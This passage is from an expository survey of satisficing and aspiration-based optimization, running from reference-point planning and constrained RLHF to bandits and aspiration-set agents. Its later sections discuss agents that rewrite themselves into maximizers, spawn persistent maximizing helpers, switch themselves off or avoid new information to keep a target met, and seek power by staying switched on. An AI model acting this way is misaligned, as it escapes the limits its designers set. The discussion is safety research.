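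In the workshop, IPRO would first find the plans with the most chairs and the most stools, (10,0) and (0,10), and then start from the aspiration point (0,0). The best policy for that point makes (5,5). Any efficient plan still missing must beat either (5,0) or (0,5), so IPRO uses those as its next aspiration points and finds (7.5,2.5) and (2.5,7.5). After the search from (0,0), every missing plan is guaranteed to be within five units of a known one on both criteria. After all three searches, it is guaranteed to be within 2.5 units. IPRO stops when this guaranteed distance is within a tolerance the user has set.

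IPRO therefore stops searching only when it has nearly covered the frontier, and it always treats higher values as better. It also depends on agents that go past an attainable target. If the agent returned (0,0) because that was the target, IPRO would record that no plan improves on (0,0) and rule out the whole workshop.

Röpke and colleagues also prove that IPRO works without an achievement function. The agent can instead treat the aspiration levels as minimum requirements and maximize the sum of the rewards. For the target (4,2), every plan from (4,6) to (8,2) then scores 10, so the agent may return any of them, but it would not return (4,2), which scores 6.

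These guarantees assume that training finds the best policy, which neural networks often fail to do. IPRO has a repair step that replays its earlier searches when a new policy shows that one of them went wrong. Röpke and colleagues tested it in three simulated environments with three learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN), running each combination five times. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades treasure against fuel. In Minecart, a cart collects two kinds of ore and also tries to save fuel. In MO-Reacher, the agent tries to stay close to four balls at once. The table gives the average distance to the farthest efficient outcome that a method missed, so lower is better:

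| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The last two methods use weighted sums. They do badly in Deep Sea Treasure because no weights can select some of its efficient outcomes, just as no weights can select the balanced route in Büsing and colleagues' example. In Minecart, where weights can reach the efficient outcomes, they do best. IPRO is competitive in all three environments, though not with every learning algorithm, and it often needs more training because it learns one policy at a time. The distances are estimates because the true frontier is not known for every environment, so Röpke and colleagues measured against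 the combined best outcomes from all the methods.

Other work in reinforcement learning measures from an ideal point, which combines the best value of each criterion, instead of an aspiration point. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems in resource allocation, does this with a smoothed version of the minimum function. The agent does not know the ideal point in advance, so the program uses a moving estimate of it. In the workshop the ideal point is (10,10), which no plan can reach, so there is never a surplus to deal with.

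### Language models that maximize one reward and limit the others

Developers commonly tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Most versions also penalize the language model for drifting from its original behaviour. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models assign to answers.

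One reward model may not be enough to make answers both helpful and harmless. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. It maximizes helpfulness, minus the KL penalty, on the condition that the average cost stays below a threshold. Training alternates between adjusting the language model and adjusting a Lagrange multiplier, the current weight of harm in the score. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the general rule that the multiplier rises while the model violates the condition and falls, but never below zero, while the model satisfies it.

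If the model would meet the condition anyway, the multiplier settles at zero, and further reductions in harm earn no reward. Helpfulness has no threshold and always keeps its weight. A planner who used this method for the workshop might maximize chairs and require at least two stools. He would get (8,2), the same result as from Wierzbicki's 1980 function with soft constraints. If the workshop had been making three chairs and seven stools, the method would cut the stools to two, because extra stools don't raise the objective.

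An experiment in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows this effect with the roles reversed. The method maximizes a safety score and requires an average helpfulness score of at least −0.6473. On about 74,000 training examples, it raised safety from −1.90 to −1.60 and helpfulness from −0.8867 to −0.6479. On about 7,000 test examples, helpfulness was slightly higher, at −0.6287. Helpfulness improved only because the original model fell short of the requirement, and it stopped improving near the required level.

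*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes the switch explicit by replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average cost exceeds the threshold. Below the threshold the penalty is zero, so only helpfulness contributes to the training signal. The paper argues against the multiplier because the multiplier's guarantees hold only for an average over successive versions of the model, and averaging the parameters of a large model isn't possible.

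### Satisficing while the model writes

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the same structure while a model is generating an answer and presents it as satisficing in Simon's sense. The method, SITAlign, leaves the model's parameters alone, so the thresholds can differ between users. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, SITAlign takes ten candidate tokens and estimates, for each reward, how the finished answer would score if it continued with that token. It then calculates the multipliers and shifts the probabilities towards tokens with a high value of

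Q_1 + λ_2·Q_2 + … + λ_N·Q_N

Here Q_1 is the estimate for the main reward, which always has a weight of 1. Each other reward has its own multiplier λ, which is zero when the model exceeds that reward's threshold.

Suppose two candidate tokens are equally likely. The first leads to a helpfulness score of 2 and a harmlessness score of −14, and the second to scores of 1 and −6. If the harmlessness threshold is −12 and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, optimizing for helpfulness alone gives the first token a probability of 73%. The average harmlessness is then about −11.8, which is above the threshold, so λ, the weight on harmlessness, is zero. With a threshold of −10, λ rises to 0.125 and the two tokens become equally likely again.

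The threshold applies to the average, so in the example the method meets its threshold of −12 even though 73% of the time it picks the token that leads to −14. RAD, a follow-up method described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just the average. Like SITAlign, the paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

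SITAlign's harmlessness threshold of −12 comes from a small experiment. An open model, Zephyr-7B, answered test prompts, and its answers were scored for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or more to be harmless. The SITAlign paper concludes that reaching the threshold is sufficient and maximizing harmlessness is unnecessary. But up to a tenth of the answers that reach −12 may still be harmful, so whether the threshold is sufficient depends on how bad those answers are.

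In the main test, SITAlign maximized helpfulness subject to a minimum threshold on harmlessness. GPT-4 compared its answers with those of a baseline model, and its rate on each measure was the share of comparisons it won or tied. The harmlessness threshold corresponded to a rate of 50%. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* reports that SITAlign's helpfulness rate was 22.3% better than that of MOD, which maximizes a weighted combination of the rewards, but MOD scored higher on harmlessness. Raising the threshold made SITAlign's answers less helpful, while harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off.

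SITAlign is only partly a satisficing method. Simon's job-seeker has an aspiration level for every criterion and stops when a job meets them all. SITAlign has levels for every reward except the main one, helpfulness. It gives no credit for harmlessness above its threshold, but it always gives credit for more helpfulness, limited only by the KL penalty and the thresholds on the other rewards. Its designers leave open whether their approach would reduce the harm that comes from pursuing a reward too far.

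### Thresholds on every reward

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) had already studied that harm in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and beyond what they call the proxy point, answers get worse as the reward rises. They wanted to raise each reward to its proxy point and no further.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply resembled a reference reply (the METEOR score), and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other measures of text quality and diversity stood in for human judgement. To find the proxy points, they trained models on one reward at a time and noted where the average stopped rising and began to fall. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best combination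 differs from the two separate peaks, so they then fitted a surface to the results of all these runs.

Several training objectives could use these points as thresholds. They differ in what they maximize and in how they treat a reward that has gone above its threshold:

| Method | What it maximizes | Effect of a reward above its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards, with limited drift from the original model | Keeps its full weight |
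| PPO-SAT | Nothing, but it penalizes squared distance from the thresholds | Counts as an error |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards, with limited drift | Breaks a constraint |
| µ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Loses its weight |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Can get a negative weight |

PPO-SAT resembles goal programming because it penalizes deviations on both sides of a target and the designer has to choose the weights. µ-PPO and ξ-PPO set thresholds for the two rewards and keep the model as close as possible to the original while meeting them. Once the thresholds are met, these methods undo unnecessary changes. For the workshop, this would be like asking for at least four chairs and two stools and otherwise staying as close as possible to the current plan.

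µ-PPO and ξ-PPO gave the best results over five runs each, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. µ-PPO met its thresholds but continued to rise past the proxy point for intent, which Moskovitz and colleagues think may explain the difference. A reward that has lost its weight can still go up as a side effect of training on the other reward. A system may therefore stop valuing more of something and nevertheless produce more of it. ξ-PPO stayed close to both thresholds because it pushes back from above as well as from below.

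Both Ogryczak and Luque et al. assumed that more of each criterion is better, so they had good reason to criticize penalties on surplus. That assumption fails for a reward model beyond its proxy point. If the workshop's count of chairs included some that fall apart because the workers hurried, a planner might sensibly want exactly four.

ξ-PPO did worse when Moskovitz and colleagues set the thresholds 10% lower or 10% higher. With low thresholds, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. With high thresholds, the model pursued the rewards beyond their useful range. The method therefore needs well-placed thresholds, and finding them takes some access to the true measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run, which saved computation and worked well, though they caution that the range of sensible thresholds was small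 in their problem. With one small model, one dataset and automatic measures in place of human ratings, the experiment leaves open how well the approach carries over to larger systems.

A threshold also takes effect only as fast as the multipliers respond. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented the constrained method with a single reward model for comparison. It found that the function that kept the multipliers between −1 and 1 also slowed them down, so a multiplier stayed high for too long after the model had met its threshold. The re-implementation replaced this function with simple clipping at the same limits and used the most cautious of several estimates of the proxy point.

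### Bandits that stop exploring

The language-model methods determine how to value an outcome above the threshold. Simon's house seller also had to decide when to stop looking, which is the central problem in a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know. Each choice gives a noisy reward from one arm and no information about the others, so the agent has to divide its trials between learning about the arms and collecting reward. Researchers usually measure performance by regret, which is the gap between the best arm's average reward and the chosen arm's, summed over all trials.

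Takahashi and colleagues developed a bandit rule called risk-sensitive satisficing, which Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse. The agent has an aspiration level S. It values each option by the product of two numbers, the option's share of all past trials and the amount by which its average reward so far exceeds S:

value of option i = (n_i / N) · (average reward of i − S)

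It always chooses the option with the highest value. Suppose it has tried option A 80 times and option B 20 times:

| Option | Trials | Average reward | Value with S = 0.6 | Value with S = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.65 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| B | 20 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

With S at 0.6, both options are good enough, and the agent chooses A even though B has done better so far. It would prefer B only if B's average exceeded 0.80. With S at 0.9, neither option is good enough, so both values are negative. B has fewer trials, so its value is closer to zero and the agent tries it.

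Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025), in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, describe the rule as one that stops exploring as soon as it finds an option above the aspiration level S. Shinriki and colleagues' analysis shows why the agent usually stays with that option. Multiplying every value by N doesn't change their order, and each trial of an option then adds the reward minus S to that option's value. If A's true average is 0.65 and S is 0.6, each trial of A adds 0.05 on average, so A's lead tends to grow. If A's early rewards were lucky and its true average were 0.5, each trial would subtract 0.1 on average, and the agent would eventually leave it.

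The agent stops searching but still gives some weight to surplus, since it prefers the option with the higher average when two have been tried equally often. An achievement function, by contrast, would always rank B above A on these averages.

### When the level is too high

If S lies above every option's true average, each trial lowers the value of whichever option the agent tries, including the best one, so the agent never settles on one. Over time, each option's share of the trials becomes inversely proportional to its shortfall, the gap between S and its true average. With true averages of 0.8 and 0.5 and S at 1.0, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.5, so the agent gives the better option about five trials in every seven. Each of the other two trials earns 0.3 less on average, so regret grows by about 86 per 1,000 trials for as long as the agent continues.

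Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options whose success probabilities were randomly drawn. With S at 1.0, the basic rule's regret grew linearly. A version that adjusts its own level had much lower regret, and also did better than SAT-UCB+, a competing satisficing method. It lowers S towards the average of the best option so far as evidence accumulates against the others. If the best option averages 0.8 and the only other option averages 0.5, the formula leaves S at 1.0 after two trials of the other option, lowers it to about 0.84 after ten and to about 0.80 after twenty. Simon also expected people to lower their aspirations in harsh surroundings. But the self-adjusting version never raises the level above where it started, so it can't help an agent whose level starts too low.

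A reference-point program has a model of the feasible plans, so when its target is out of reach, it calculates the nearest efficient plan once and returns it. The bandit agent, by contrast, has to learn from experience that its aspiration level is unrealistic, and the basic rule cannot use that information.

In the other half of the experiment, S lay midway between the true averages of the best and second-best options. Shinriki and colleagues call this the optimal level. Only the best option meets it, so satisficing is equivalent to maximizing, and the basic rule again had lower regret than SAT-UCB+. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi had proved in 2019 that with such a level, regret stays below a finite bound however long the agent continues. But setting this level requires knowing roughly how good the best options are.

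Ito and colleagues extend the rule to problems where the best choice depends on context, using a neural network to predict rewards. One of their tests used sensor data from space shuttles, where about 80% of the records belong to one class and the goal was more than 99% accuracy. Over 10,000 steps, averaged across 100 simulations, their method had lower regret than the other algorithms they tried. Regret measures how far each choice falls short of the best option, so low regret shows that satisficing can be an efficient way to find good options, but not that the agent settled for less than the best.

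### Counting only the shortfall

Other researchers changed the performance measure as well as the algorithm. Satisficing regret counts only the amount by which the chosen option's average falls short of the threshold, so an option above the threshold adds no regret. With a single criterion, this is like Lewandowski and Wierzbicki's function with β = 0, whose score also stops rising at the aspiration level.

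Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, give the example of a cloud-service operator who wants at least 99% of requests to finish on time and usually has no need to find the configuration with the highest percentage. Their algorithm, SELECT, works in rounds:

1. It runs an ordinary maximizing algorithm for a while and picks an option at random from those the algorithm chose.
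2. It tries this option a fixed number of times.
3. It keeps choosing the option and calculates a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of the option's average. If the bound falls below the threshold, SELECT starts a new round.

If some option exceeds the threshold, the expected satisficing regret stays below a constant, however long the agent runs. This requires continued checking, because an agent that explored for a while and then committed for good would have a small chance of choosing a bad option, and its losses would then grow forever. If no option meets the threshold, SELECT keeps starting new rounds, and Feng and colleagues prove that its ordinary regret then has the same bound as the maximizing algorithm's. SAT-UCB, an earlier method by Michel and colleagues, also combines constant satisficing regret with good ordinary performance when the threshold is out of reach, but its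 guarantee depends on a clear gap between the threshold and the best option below it.

SELECT thus approaches the best option when the threshold is out of reach, as a reference-point method does. When the threshold is easy, SELECT stops searching, and its measure of success, satisficing regret, doesn't count any improvement beyond the threshold. The bound on this regret shrinks as the gap between the best option and the threshold grows, so the agent can learn to meet an easy target with less regret. The workshop's program instead uses the same kind of slack to make more chairs and stools.

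The constant bound holds on average, but individual runs can do much worse. Feng and colleagues show that large losses can be too common under SELECT, and their modified version, SELECT-LITE, makes them rarer while keeping the constant bound on average. An earlier paper, *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), by Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, has the agent set both an aspiration level and how sure it wants to be that an option meets it. If the agent accepts even a small chance of error, such as 5%, it can stop exploring after a limited number of trials, and its expected regret can stay bounded.

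## Achievement functions capped at the aspiration

Satisficing regret gives a bandit agent no credit for results above its threshold. The workshop's planner can try the same repair on his own program, which otherwise fills all ten hours however little he asks for. He caps the score at zero:

s(q, a) = min( 0, min_i (q_i − a_i) )

The cap doesn't change the scores of plans that fall short of the target, and he still gets any efficient plan he names. But if the target is four chairs and two stools, every plan with at least that many of each scores 0, as in Lewandowski and Wierzbicki's function when β is zero. These plans form the triangle with corners at (4,2), (8,2) and (4,6). The triangle has an area of 8, and the feasible plans cover an area of 50, so about a sixth of the feasible plans now tie.

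The cap removes the reward for going past the target, but it doesn't make the program stop there. Fifteen plans in whole numbers meet the target. One takes six hours, two take seven, three take eight, four take nine and five take all ten. A program that picks one at random returns the six-hour plan, (4,2), once in fifteen times and a ten-hour plan once in three. On average it uses about 8.7 hours. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear models, moves from corner to corner, so it would return one of the triangle's three corners, two of which use all ten hours.

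### What breaks the tie

Reference-point programs normally include an augmentation term, which rules out inefficient plans. If the planner keeps this term, it alone ranks the plans that meet the target. Suppose he adds one millionth of the summed surpluses to the capped score. Then (4,2) still scores 0, but every plan on the efficient edge from (8,2) to (4,6) scores 0.000004. The best plans again use all ten hours, and they would with a smaller multiple too.

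Taking the term out has a cost below the target: with wood for only six chairs, a planner who asks for (8,1) could again get (6,0). He can avoid this by capping each term of the sum as well:

s(q, a) = min( 0, min_i (q_i − a_i) ) + ε · Σ_i min( 0, q_i − a_i )

Now the sum counts only shortfalls. The plan (6,1) beats (6,0) because it supplies the one stool he asked for, and it ties with (6,4). This is Ogryczak's model without its final tie-break on surpluses. It handles an unattainable target fairly well, but for the target (4,2) the fifteen plans still tie.

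The planner could also break ties in favour of the fewest hours by subtracting a millionth of the hours worked from the achievement function. The program then returns (4,2) and leaves four hours free, as he wanted.

It gets there by maximizing free hours, however, so if the workers could skip the sanding without changing the number of chairs, the plan would leave it out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's problem of the unlisted attribute now arises in the tie-breaker instead of the target. It is probably a smaller problem there, since the program can spoil at most six pieces of furniture and leaves the other four hours unused. But a rule for choosing among acceptable plans is still an objective, and the program will optimize it as far as it can.

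### The chance of success

So far every plan has delivered exactly what it promised. Suppose instead that each product independently loses one unit with probability 0.1, because a chair breaks or a stool goes missing. The planner needs four chairs and two stools at the end of the day:

| Plan | Hours | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|
| (4,2) | 6 | 0.81 |
| (5,2) | 7 | 0.90 |
| (5,3) | 8 | 1 |
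| (6,4) | 10 | 1 |

A program that maximizes the chance of success never chooses (4,2). It makes at least one spare of each product, which is reasonable. In this example, it gains nothing from going past eight hours, because the workshop never loses more than one unit of either product.

Real losses seldom have such a clear limit. Suppose the chance of losing at least one unit of a product is 0.1, at least two 0.01, at least three 0.001, and so on. Then (5,3) succeeds with probability 0.980 and (6,4) with probability 0.998, so the program again uses all ten hours. With twenty hours, it would use all of those too, because each extra spare makes failure a little less likely.

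*Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes this behaviour in a paperclip-making agent that would "obsessively count the ones it has already". If the agent's utility stops rising at some number of paperclips, it may have made enough and still gain by checking once more. A reader of the post made the general point that such an agent is an ordinary maximizer of a new utility that is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

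Armstrong's own satisficer therefore has its threshold on expected utility, the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. If the target is nine paperclips, it meets its target once it is 90% sure of having made ten, so it has no reason to count them again.

Another reader objected that the agent would also be content with a 10^−100 chance of getting 10^101 paperclips, because that gamble averages ten. An agent can accept such absurd gambles if it averages the possible results before applying the cap. If it caps each result first and then averages, it will refuse the gamble and take nine paperclips for certain, but it will also pile up spares. The workshop's capped score works this second way if the program maximizes its average, which is −0.19 for (4,2) and 0 for (5,3).

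A threshold on the probability avoids both faults. The planner accepts any plan that meets the target with probability 0.8 or more. The plan (4,2) qualifies at 0.81, and raising that probability to 1 would not make it more acceptable. He rejects the paperclip gamble because it almost never meets the target. If he sets the threshold at 0.95 instead, the smallest plan that qualifies is (5,3), which gives him the margin he wants without pressure to add more.

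With the threshold at 0.8, all fifteen qualifying plans still tie, so he needs a tie-breaker as before. He also has to decide what the program should do when no plan reaches the threshold. The natural answer is to come as close as possible, but then the program is maximizing the probability of success again, at least until it reaches the threshold.

A designer who wants a long-running agent to keep its target met may require that its expected utility never later fall below the threshold. Armstrong replied to such a proposal that the agent could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold. Without new information, its estimate would never fall. A probability threshold has the same loophole if it refers to the agent's own later estimates.

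### Whether a satisficer would stay one

An agent able to rewrite its own program, or to write others, has more options than a workshop does, and the cap ranks those options by the same rule. Armstrong's main argument concerns such agents. Let U be the quantity that the agent has a target for. He claims that, in general,

E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U)

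where E stands for the expected value. The reason is simple. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes takes a different one.

Suppose a satisficer has a strategy for reaching its level. It could instead rewrite itself as a maximizer and leave the strategy to the maximizer. If the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, this is the easier way to reach the level. Armstrong concludes that without very well-made rules against this, we should assume satisficers "are as likely to be as dangerous as maximisers".

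The inequality is hard to dispute. It compares agents that are alike in everything else, and Armstrong sets aside the case where others punish an agent for being a maximizer, though that case may matter more than he allows. One reader argued that an attempt to take over the world would arouse opposition and might fail, so a satisficer could do better by making modest demands that people are willing to grant.

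The step from the inequality to the conclusion is weaker. If the satisficer can already reach its level, staying as it is and becoming a maximizer are both good enough, and it has no reason to prefer either, so "want" in the title is too strong for this case. Armstrong gets a preference only by supposing that the agent takes the easier route, a tie-breaker that his definition of a satisficer doesn't contain. He replied in the discussion that becoming a maximizer always meets the requirement, whereas staying a satisficer might not.

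In the workshop, the planner's capped program could schedule four chairs and two stools itself, or it could start an ordinary reference-point program and give it the tools. The ordinary program would make (6,4), but both options score 0. If ties go to the plan with the fewest hours, including the ordinary program's hours, the capped program does the work itself. If ties go to the option that takes the least planning, it may well start the ordinary program, which is ready-made.

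A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has a real preference for becoming a maximizer. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is nine expected paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a fair coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. Sally knows that after winning she will take the nine, because nine meets her target. Her expected total is therefore 8.5, which is too low. She can meet her target only by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss, because she will then hold out for ten and her expected total will be exactly nine.

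Sally has this problem because she decides one step at a time. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance, she would decide to turn down the nine, and she could do so without becoming a maximizer in anything else. Armstrong still took the example as support, since an agent that chooses whole strategies would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. Another reader answered that such an agent stays closer to the original satisficer, because its old tie-breaking rule still chooses among strategies when several clear the threshold.

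The case also depends on the tenth paperclip adding to Sally's utility. If her utility is capped at nine for each possible result, as the workshop's score is capped at the target, she expects 8.5 whether or not she holds out for ten, so she gains nothing by rewriting herself. Armstrong answered objections of this kind by saying that an agent with a capped utility is already a maximizer of a bounded quantity, and that the rest of the dispute was about words.

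Armstrong also argued that several targets behave no differently from one. When a reader objected that maximizing one quantity could ruin the chances of getting enough of another, he proposed satisficing U3 = min(U1 − N1, U2 − N2), where N1 and N2 are the levels required of the two quantities. This is the plain achievement function. The reader accepted the algebra but thought that an agent with hundreds of levels to meet would find it hard to neglect anything people care about, because each neglected thing would probably be connected to a listed one. Whether that holds depends on the world, and the cap does not guarantee it.

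Several readers thought a satisficer was more likely to build a maximizing helper to gather resources for it than to rewrite itself, and that the helper would carry on after the satisficer had what it needed. Armstrong agreed that a rule against unleashing "a maximiser or something similar" would be very tricky to write. The cap doesn't discourage building such a helper, because anything that happens after the target is met scores the same.

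### Turner and Tadepalli's theorem

A plan chosen at random from the fifteen used 8.7 hours on average only because most of the acceptable plans are long. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a general result that starts from this kind of counting. Their satisficer picks uniformly at random among the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold.

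Their small example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once to a ghost or stay alive and end the game at an apple or a cherry. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign the values, and with a threshold of 3 the chances of choosing the ghost are these:

| Utility of the ghost | Assignments | Maximizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
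| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Averaged over the six assignments, the satisficer survives exactly as often as the maximizer, because two of the three outcomes require staying alive.

A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favours the first set, some reshuffling of the utilities makes it favour the second. The theorem for satisficers assumes a finite set of options and a larger set of outcomes that contains n copies of a smaller one, meaning that n different swaps of outcomes carry the smaller set into separate parts of the larger. For example, the apple and the cherry are two copies of the ghost. Each swap must also leave the set of available options unchanged. Under these assumptions, for any utility function, at least n times as many of its reshuffled versions favour the larger set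 as favour the smaller.

The result is weaker than it sounds because ties count for neither side. In the example, the satisficer favours the fruit in two assignments, is evenly split in four and never favours the ghost. Another theorem covers every procedure whose choices depend only on the options' expected utilities, including one that minimizes utility.

Turner and Tadepalli read the larger set as the outcomes that an agent can reach only by staying switched on and keeping its options open, which is what they mean by seeking power. The agent must also be competent, because a player who presses buttons at random dies early. They contrast turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination, and their satisficer is like the second driver.

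They note that their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world, and they list exceptions, such as systems whose decisions are not retargetable. The planner's program with the fewest-hours rule falls outside the theorem for satisficers because it uses something other than expected utility to choose among acceptable plans. The theorem applies to the cap when that choice is random, so a designer can avoid it by choosing the tie-breaker, though that doesn't guarantee the tie-breaker is a good one.

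The word "most" refers to reshuffled utility functions, and nobody has shown that training produces these in equal numbers. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises this objection to Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorem about optimal agents, and expects many of his remarks to hold for its successors. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of reshufflings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit it.

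His second objection is about counting states. Suppose the single state of being switched off were replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reshuffled utility functions favour going there. Either this is true, and designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a clever agent would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

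The objection applies to satisficers too. If the workshop can paint its furniture in fifteen colours, and the program lists (4,2) once for each colour but every other plan only once, then a random choice returns (4,2) with probability 15/29 instead of 1/15, even though only the list has changed.

Thorstad's point about reshuffling seems right for an agent whose values are known. It is less decisive when the values come from training. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different settings of the reward would train different internal goals into an agent. If so, a developer might produce some of the reshuffled versions by mistake. The theorem doesn't establish how many. The workshop's 8.7 hours don't depend on reshuffling. The planner's target is fixed, the fifteen plans meet it, and most of them take more than six hours.

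### Penalizing excess

A capped function gives the same score for meeting the target as for exceeding it, so the program may return either result. The planner can keep results close to the target by penalizing surplus, which makes the method similar to goal programming. Wierzbicki already allowed for this in his 1980 paper. He divides the criteria into those that should reach or exceed their levels and those that should stay close to them. His function maximizes one criterion and subtracts penalties for shortfalls in the first group and for deviations in either direction in the second.

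The idea comes from regularization, a technique for models with many solutions, in which the analyst picks the solution nearest to some reference point. It requires redefining "better" so that one plan improves on another only if the two agree on every two-sided criterion. If the number of chairs is such a criterion, making six is neither better nor worse than making four. The efficiency axiom then gives no reason to make more chairs, which removes the case for going past the target.

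The program still maximizes one criterion, and the choice of criterion determines how the spare hours are used. If the planner maximizes chairs and fixes stools at exactly two, he gets (8,2) and works a full day. If he maximizes free hours and fixes chairs at four and stools at two, he gets (4,2) and the spare hours stay free.

A two-sided target also gives the agent a reason, missing in Armstrong's argument, not to hand the workshop to an ordinary maximizer. The maximizer would produce (6,4), which now scores worse than (4,2). One of Armstrong's readers made this case with a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips lies between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. An agent with this utility would strictly prefer not to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot. It would still accept an even chance of no paperclips or twenty, since that averages ten. However, a two-sided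 target doesn't stop the agent from building a helper that maximizes the two-sided score.

Such a helper might not be modest, because hitting a level exactly can take a lot of work. Suppose that in the workshop where each product loses one unit with probability 0.1, the program maximizes the chance of ending the day with exactly four chairs and two stools. Making spares no longer helps, since the plan (5,3) succeeds only if both products lose a unit, which has probability 0.01. The plan (4,2) succeeds with probability 0.81. But if each hour of inspection halves the chance of a loss, one hour raises the probability of success to 0.90, two hours to 0.95, three to 0.98 and four to 0.99. The program therefore spends all four spare hours on inspection, and the workers are back to a ten-hour day without making any extra furniture. An agent with more resources could go on to add better locks, duplicate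 records and guards.

A probability threshold limits this as it limited the spares. At 0.8 the program needs no inspection, and at 0.95 it needs two hours.

The other drawback is that the program penalizes harmless improvements. Suppose that offcuts from the chairs yield two extra stools without extra time or wood. With equal penalties for surplus and shortfall, (4,4) scores the same as (4,0), so four stools are as bad as none. If the workers can burn the extra stools, the program will have them do it. It can also get around the inspections by having the workers make five chairs and three stools, wait to see what breaks, and burn any surplus, which hits the target every time.

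A smaller penalty for surplus removes some of this. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a missing unit and 0.01 for an extra one, and the program minimizes the average total penalty, with no inspection and no burning. The average is 0.2 for the plan (4,2), 0.018 for (5,3) and 0.038 for (6,4). The program therefore chooses (5,3), which makes one spare of each and is about what a sensible planner would do. Any surplus penalty below one ninth gives the same plan, so the number doesn't have to be exact. But if burning is free, even a penalty of 0.01 is enough reason to burn the two stools made from offcuts.

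## Agents that aim for a set of acceptable outcomes

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that does not score outcomes. The user specifies a set of acceptable outcome vectors, called the aspiration set, and the agent must keep its expected outcome vector inside that set. The agent gains nothing by reaching one part of the set rather than another. If the planner accepts four chairs and anything from two to four stools, the agent can keep the two stools made from offcuts instead of burning them.

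### A range instead of a score

The paper comes from SatisfIA, Jobst Heitzig's research project on non-maximizing agents at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. On its website, SatisfIA gives the example of a powerful AI system that manages the climate. Its task could be to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering the world's GDP, instead of maximizing some complicated function of temperature and GDP.

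The criteria in this design are only measurements, and a higher value is not necessarily better. Dima and colleagues use the example of a shopper who wants ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mixture, for at most one euro each. The criteria are oranges, apples and money spent. The aspiration set includes every mixture that adds up to ten, so the agent never has to combine fruit and money into one number. The set must be convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The agent often randomizes between courses of action, so the average of two acceptable outcomes has to be acceptable too.

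SatisfIA distinguishes its approach from satisficing. It describes a satisficer as an agent that still has an objective function it would rather increase, but stops partway because going further would take too much effort. The project aims to avoid such functions because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An aspiration set solves only part of this problem. If the aspiration is badly measured, an agent asked for four chairs can still make four that fall apart, but it has no reason to make forty.

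### Passing the aspiration from hour to hour

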